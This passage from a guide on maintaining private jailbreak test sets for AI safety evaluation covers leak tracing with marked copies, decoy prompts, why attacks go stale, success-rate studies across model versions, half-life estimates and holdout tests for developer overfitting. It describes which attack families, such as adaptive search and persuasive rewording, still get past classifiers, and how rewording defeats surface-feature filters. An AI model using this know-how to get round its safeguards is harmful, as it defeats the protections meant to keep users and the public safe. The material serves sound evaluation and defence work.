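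### Tracing a leak with marked copies

Auriemma's packet showed that the leak came from his report but not which partner was responsible, presumably because every partner had received the same details. A finder can avoid this by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. Each prompt could have two versions that differ in a few unimportant words, and each recipient could get a different combination of versions. Seven such prompts are enough to tell 80 recipients apart, because they give 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

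A leak may contain only some of the prompts. If three of the seven marked prompts appear on a forum, they narrow 80 recipients down to about ten. Marking more prompts helps because a partial leak is then likely to include more marked ones. But a leaker can remove the marks entirely by rewording the prompts or asking a language model to do so. Two recipients can also compare their copies, find the differences and mix the two versions.

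Marking copies with small changes in wording can also alter how often a jailbreak works, so two evaluators with different copies may get different success rates for the same model. The finder should test every version beforehand, or keep the important prompts identical and mark only the supporting material. Attack code is easier to mark, because a programmer can reorder some instructions or rename variables without affecting what the code does.

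A match shows whose copy leaked but not how it leaked. The recipient may have sold it, lost it to a thief or handed it over under a legal order, and each calls for a different response. Microsoft took about two months after noticing the match in 2012 to name DPTech. A finder should be at least as careful before accusing anyone, because a thief could also leak a copy to discredit the recipient.

### Access logs

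Logs of who opened each file, and when, can help investigators work out how a marked copy leaked. If only one person at the recipient ever opened it, investigators know whom to ask first. If an unfamiliar computer downloaded it at 3 a.m., theft is more likely. The logs should be stored on a separate machine, because an intruder who can read the attack may also be able to erase logs kept alongside it.

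Logs don't show whether someone photographed the screen or remembered what they read. They also help only if somebody reviews them and can recognise unusual use. According to Tom's Hardware, the Mythos group asked the model for simple things like websites and avoided questions about hacking so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The group reportedly still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg reported on it.

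### Decoy prompts

Security teams sometimes plant a fake password in a file and wait for somebody to try it. A finder can do the same with attacks by adding a few decoys to each recipient's copy. These look like working jailbreaks but do nothing, and they contain phrases that nobody would type by chance. Developers then watch for those phrases in live traffic. If each recipient gets different decoys, developers can also tell whose copy leaked.

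Whether decoy prompts reveal a leak depends on how many of the prompts a thief tries. If a set of 100 prompts includes five decoys, for example, someone who tries ten at random has about a 42% chance of using at least one. The finder can improve the odds by listing the decoys first or claiming high success rates for them, but honest recipients then need to know which prompts to leave out of their results. Telling them makes the decoys less effective against dishonest recipients, though the decoys still work against thieves who take the prompts without the instructions.

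Developers have to cooperate, because only they can see the traffic to their models. Showing them the decoys is safe enough if the decoys have nothing in common with the real attacks, since developers then learn nothing about the test. The method does not work when misusers run an open-weight model on their own computers, because no developer can see that traffic.

Misusers can also watch for attacks. SentinelOne's researchers thought some groups were setting up decoy SharePoint servers to collect other people's exploits, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*. Someone could collect jailbreaks in the same way by running a website that offers cheap access to a popular model and records every prompt. Evaluators should therefore run private attacks only through services they have checked.

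### Responding to a leak

FireEye could respond quickly because it knew what it had lost and how to recognise it. A finder can prepare in the same way by keeping a list of who holds which parts of the attack, and by leaving a sealed copy with a custodian. If the attack leaks, the custodian can give it to developers that haven't seen it, even if the finder is asleep or on holiday. The response could then go as follows:

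1. The custodian confirms that the material is real by comparing it with the sealed copy, and checks whether it could be a reconstruction or an independent discovery.
2. Everyone who agreed to the terms gets the warning those terms require. The finder stops sending new material to anyone whose copy may have leaked.
3. Affected developers get the complete attack, not just the part that has appeared in public, because whoever leaked one part may have the rest.
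4. Developers block the attack and search their stored traffic for earlier uses. They suspend accounts that used it to do harm, but should first check that these don't belong to authorised testers.
5. Investigators compare the marks and logs, and give the suspected recipient a chance to explain.
6. The finder publishes what leaked and when, so that readers can treat later test results with suitable caution.

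The search in the fourth step matters because blocking the attack doesn't undo what people have already gained by misusing it. Similarly, when intruders stole cryptographic keys in the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft told customers to replace their keys as well as install the update.

FireEye's approach of publishing detection signatures is harder to use for jailbreaks, because a public filter rule that lists the forbidden wording would spread the attack further. Developers can instead exchange the prompts privately and train their classifiers on them. For open-weight models, whoever finds the attack could offer a trained classifier to companies that run the model for customers. That would protect those services, but people who run the model themselves to misuse it would leave the classifier out.

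## Keeping a private attack set from going stale

A private attack set can lose its value as a test even if nobody leaks it. Developers keep changing their models and safeguards, and attacks stop working. A falling success rate may mean that the safeguards have become stronger in general, or that the set has gone stale because the safeguards have adapted only to its attacks.

### Why attacks stop working

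Attacks stop working for four main reasons:

- The developer trains on attacks that an evaluator has shared with it. This is often the purpose of sharing them.
- A classifier learns the surface features of the attacks, such as a stock phrase or an odd format, and not the harmful request inside. It then misses the same request in a different disguise.
- A new model behaves differently. An attack that depends on how one model reads encoded text may fail on its successor for reasons unrelated to safety.
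- Someone else finds and reports the same attack, and the developer fixes it. The owner of the set may never hear about the report.

| Cause | Does the lower score mean better protection? | How an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training on shared attacks | Against those attacks, and perhaps against similar ones | Try attacks the developer hasn't seen |
| Learning surface features | Very little | Reword the attacks |
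| A different model | Not necessarily | See whether the model can handle harmless requests in the same format |
| Someone else's report | Against that attack, and perhaps against similar ones | Ask the developer about recent fixes and try variants |

Putting a harmless request inside the jailbreak helps identify the second and third causes. In the bakery example, the customer could ask for the opening hours using the wording of W. If the chatbot refuses, its filter is probably reacting to the wording. If it answers with nonsense, it may no longer understand requests in that form. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can raise a robustness score by training a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. They recommend reading robustness scores alongside capability scores, because a system can be perfectly safe by doing nothing.

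### Old attacks on newer models

Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, which succeeded 78.8% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. These figures can't show how fast the attacks wore out, because the team compared the models side by side and did not retest the same attacks over time. For 28 of the 30, the team tried to match a published result on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The inventors had probably tuned their attacks to those models, which could explain part of the drop on GPT-5.1.

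An attack's age is also a poor guide to whether it still works. On GPT-5.1, one attack from October 2024 succeeded 78% of the time, while one from June 2025 never succeeded. How an attack disguises the request seems to matter more. Attacks that present the request as code or another structured format succeeded 65% of the time on average, compared with 26% for attacks that scramble it.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. Success rates were lower on newer models, most clearly within the same family. However, small models sometimes resisted better than large ones because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions. A more capable successor might follow them, so an attack that fails today could work later.

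*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and found that robustness didn't always improve from one release to the next. Franco counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
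| Persuasive rewording, with no feedback from the model | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Automated search that adapts to the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed disguises almost never worked, even in about 47,000 attempts on each of the first two models. Adaptive search still worked on all three models. A private set containing only fixed disguises would have given them an almost perfect score.

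Some of the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could be due to a stronger attacker, because Franco used a newer language model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. The fall from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is mostly due to Fable 5 responding less often. Under adaptive search, Opus 4.8 responded to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 to 56%. Among prompts that got a response, the search succeeded about 10% of the time on both models. Declining to respond does protect against misuse, but it could also block harmless requests.

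A new model's defences may improve in only one subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report on FAR.AI's tests, compares Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. An evaluator who tested only biology would have wrongly concluded that the attacks had stopped working on Grok.

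### How few examples a developer needs

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave an early demonstration that a developer can block a whole class of attacks after seeing very few of them. Their most successful method worked like this:

1. The defender sees one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies.
2. A language model writes imitations of each example for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
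3. The defender trains a classifier on the examples, the imitations and ordinary user queries, so that it learns to block attacks without blocking everyone else.
4. The team tests the classifier on new attacks that use the same strategies, and on altered versions of those strategies. For example, one altered version uses Morse code in place of a simpler cipher.

Averaged over GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on the original strategies and more than 15 on the altered ones. Much of this drop came from the imitations. Without them, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests, compared with 1.3% when the full number was used.

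Another of the five methods had a language model write text-matching rules. With one example per strategy, the rules also cut the success rate of the original strategies by a factor of more than 15. They were noticeably less effective against the altered versions, as an evaluator would expect from a defence that relies on surface features.

The altered versions were still based on attacks the defender had seen, so the experiment doesn't show that the classifier would stop an entirely new strategy. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know about the defence may design attacks to evade it, and that quick repairs are not enough where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

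Later events support both the result and the warning. Anthropic says its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked nearly all uses of the technique in Amazon's report. But AISI's Boundary Point attack got past classifiers from two companies.

Based on the experiment, giving a developer one attack from each family in a private set can stop most of the other attacks in those families from working. Much of that is real protection for users, but the evaluator also loses most of its test.

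### How long it takes to break a model

Evaluators can also measure how long experts need to find a new attack, which doesn't depend on a fixed attack set. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the later system as on the earlier one.

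In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) explains the 40-fold increase. The first model took about ten minutes because his team used a public attack it already knew. The second took more than seven hours, so the ratio compares reusing an old attack with finding one that worked on the newer model. Part of the increase probably reflects the known attack no longer working, which is a form of staleness.

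Davies calls the measure rough and notes that attackers are improving too. His team has broken every model it has tried. The time needed to break a model also depends heavily on the subject: one model took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. He credits the progress mainly to developers' spending on classifiers and special training, because more capable models were only slightly more robust. Attacks will therefore probably stop working soonest in the subjects where developers invest most.

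The UK AI Security Institute doesn't appear to have published a newer comparison of this kind. CNAS reported in 2026 that the institute had broken GPT-5.5 within six hours. That is close to the seven hours for the earlier model, but the tests may have differed too much for the two figures to show a trend.

### A half-life for attacks

The owner of a set can plan its upkeep with a simple model. If attacks stop working at a constant rate, the share that still works after t months is

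2^(−t/h),

where h is the half-life, the time in which half of them stop working. For illustration, with a half-life of three months, half the attacks survive three months and a quarter survive six.

If half the attacks stop working every three months, the owner needs about 18 new attacks a month (80 × ln 2 / 3) to keep 80 working at all times. Adding 40 attacks once a quarter takes only about 13 a month, but the set shrinks to 40 working attacks before each renewal.

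Producing eighteen attacks a month may be manageable if software can generate them. If each one takes a specialist team three months, that rate would require about 55 teams working continuously. On these assumptions, evaluators can't keep a large stock of the strongest attacks, so they should use the few they have sparingly.

For comparison, Ablon and Bogart put the average lifetime of software exploits at 6.9 years, which would mean a half-life of just under five years. At that rate, an owner would need only about one new exploit a month to keep 80 working.

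No published study appears to have measured the half-life of jailbreaks by re-running one private set at regular intervals. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a July 2026 post, uses the same formula but assumes the half-life. It asks when an attacker should use a jailbreak that may soon stop working but would be worth more on a future model. If misuse becomes more valuable by the same amount every τ months, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

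2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

and the best delay is h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative. The post takes τ to be about 4.3 months. A half-life of three months then gives almost no reason to wait, while a half-life of 12 months gives a best delay of about 13 months. The post's conclusion that attackers may hold jailbreaks back for months or years therefore depends on a number nobody has measured. If it is right, an evaluator who collects only attacks seen in use will miss some of the strongest.

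An owner could estimate the half-life of its set by repeating a test with the same judge and number of tries. For example, if 80 attacks worked in January and 50 of them still worked in April, the half-life would be 3 / log₂(80/50), or about 4.4 months.

A single half-life can still mislead. If half the attacks have a half-life of one month and the other half 12 months, 72% survive the first month. Extrapolating from that month gives a six-month survival rate of 14%, but the true figure is 36%, because the fragile attacks fail early and the remaining ones last longer. Attacks also fail in groups, since one patch can stop every attack built on the same template and one new model can stop half the set at once, so an owner needs some attacks in reserve.

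### Testing whether a developer has fitted to the set

An evaluator can withhold part of the set to tell whether a developer's safeguards have improved in general or only against the attacks the developer has seen. For example, an evaluator with 200 attacks could split them at random, give the developer half, and run both halves again after the developer has strengthened its safeguards.

| | Success rate before | Success rate after | Fall |
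|---|---|---|---|
| 100 shared attacks | 40% | 4% | 36 points |
| 100 withheld attacks | 40% | 28% | 12 points |

The developer never saw the withheld attacks, so the 12-point drop in their success rate reflects general improvement. The success rate of the shared attacks fell 24 points more, and that extra drop is specific to the attacks the developer saw. If the developer published only the 4% success rate for the shared half, readers would think the model seven times as resistant to unfamiliar attacks as the withheld half suggests.

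With one try per attack, the evaluator can be fairly sure of the fitting, because the gap between the halves is 14 to 34 points, allowing for a reasonable margin of error. The general improvement is less certain. If nothing had changed, a difference as large as that between 40 and 28 successes in 100 tries would occur by chance about one time in 14. More tries per attack would reduce this uncertainty.

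The result also depends on how the evaluator splits the set. If both halves contain versions of the same template, a developer who trains against one half also fits to the other, and the evaluator will mistake some of that fitting for general improvement. To avoid this, the evaluator should group the attacks into families and keep all of each family in the same half. This makes the test less precise if there are only a few families, because one unusually strong family can change the result.

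Two other changes could have caused the 12-point fall. The developer may have released a new model between the tests, in which case the evaluator should ask to test the old model with the new safeguards. Or the safeguards may refuse more queries of every kind. To check for this, Peng and colleagues measured how often their defences refused ordinary queries that people had sent to ChatGPT, and an evaluator should do the same.

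### Maintaining the set

#### Withheld portions and renewal

Keeping test prompts private is already common in ordinary safety testing. Maple and colleagues describe how MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark divides more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private test set. But a private test set doesn't stay unseen if the evaluator keeps sending it to a developer's servers. The owner of an attack set should therefore leave some attacks unused and add them to the test on a schedule. Adding some every quarter, and again after a major model release, would be a reasonable start.

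Some new attacks can reuse known ideas. Timm and colleagues expect developers to have patched widely circulated prompts, so they write new prompts using the mechanisms behind public attacks. Their 67 building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. This makes the set easy to renew, but a developer that learns to recognise the common building blocks could block many combinations at once, so the set's owner also needs attacks based on mechanisms that are not yet public.

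Each renewal changes how hard the test is, so the owner should run the old and new sets on the same model at least once. If the old set succeeds 10% of the time and the new one 25%, the 15-point difference comes from the sets and doesn't mean the model has become weaker.

#### Human testers

Evaluators who use a fixed set also need testers who adapt their attacks to the current safeguards, because the testers' results show whether a low success rate on the set is believable. If the set's attacks succeed 2% of the time but two testers find a universal jailbreak in an afternoon, the set is out of date. Evaluators should report the testers' hours and experience, because six hours of work by AISI's specialists is very different from six hours by beginners.

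#### Retiring and publishing dead attacks

An attack that no longer works on any current model takes up room in the test and makes models look safer on average. Before retiring one, the owner should try it many times. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has only about a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row, so 30 straight failures are good evidence that its success rate is below 10%.

Retired attacks are still useful for checking whether old weaknesses have returned, and Franco's results for Fable 5.1 are a reason to run this check after every release. The results of the check should stay separate from the main score.

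The owner can then consider publishing the retired attacks. Researchers could study them, and outsiders could check part of an old result by comparing the attacks with hashes the owner had published earlier. If a retired attack could still help someone cause serious harm, for example on an open-weight model, the owner should publish only an explanation of it.

An attack could pass through these stages:

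| Stage | Who has it | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | The owner | At a scheduled renewal |
| Scored test | The owner and whoever checks the result | After one or two rounds of testing |
| Repair | The same people and the affected developers | When it has failed repeatedly on every current model |
| Retired | The same people | When a review finds it safe to publish |
| Published | Everyone | |

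#### Dated scores

Evaluators should date every score, because it describes one attack set and one version of the safeguards at one time. They should also state the model version, the version of the set, and how much of the set the developer had seen. For example, "28% on 3 March, on attacks the developer had never received" is much more informative than "28%".

The judge also has to stay the same from one test to the next. Huang and colleagues compared eight existing methods of judging jailbreaks on 330 answers, none of which were obvious refusals. Human labellers counted about 22% of the answers as successes. The published error rates imply that one method would have counted about 92% and another about 8%. An evaluator who switched from the first to the second between two tests could report a large improvement in a model that hadn't changed. If a better judge becomes available, the evaluator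 should use it to rescore the stored answers from earlier tests.

### Sharing for repair without losing the test

Keeping an attack from the developer preserves the test but leaves users exposed to a weakness the evaluator knows about. Withholding it is hard to justify when the attack could enable serious harm.

Peng and colleagues' results suggest a way to reduce the conflict. If one example per strategy is often enough to block most attacks that use it, the evaluator can immediately share one or two attacks per strategy with the developer and keep the rest. Users get much of the protection, and the evaluator can still use the attacks it kept to test whether the fix works beyond the shared examples. If it doesn't, the evaluator shares more.

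Once this compromise has shown the developer an example from every family, the evaluator has no unseen family left for measuring general improvement. For less serious attacks, the evaluator can withhold whole families until the next scored test and then hand them over. It should set that date in advance so that it can't keep postponing repairs to get a better test. If an attack is as dangerous as the hacking jailbreak in the earlier example, the evaluator should share it at once, even though this weakens the test.

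Sharing protects fewer people when the model is open-weight, but the developer can still use the attack to strengthen its next model.

A developer that expects to be tested on withheld attack families also has a reason to look for the underlying weakness, because patching only the examples it receives would do little to improve its score on the rest. Anthropic looked for the underlying weakness when it rebuilt its safeguards after government testers broke them.
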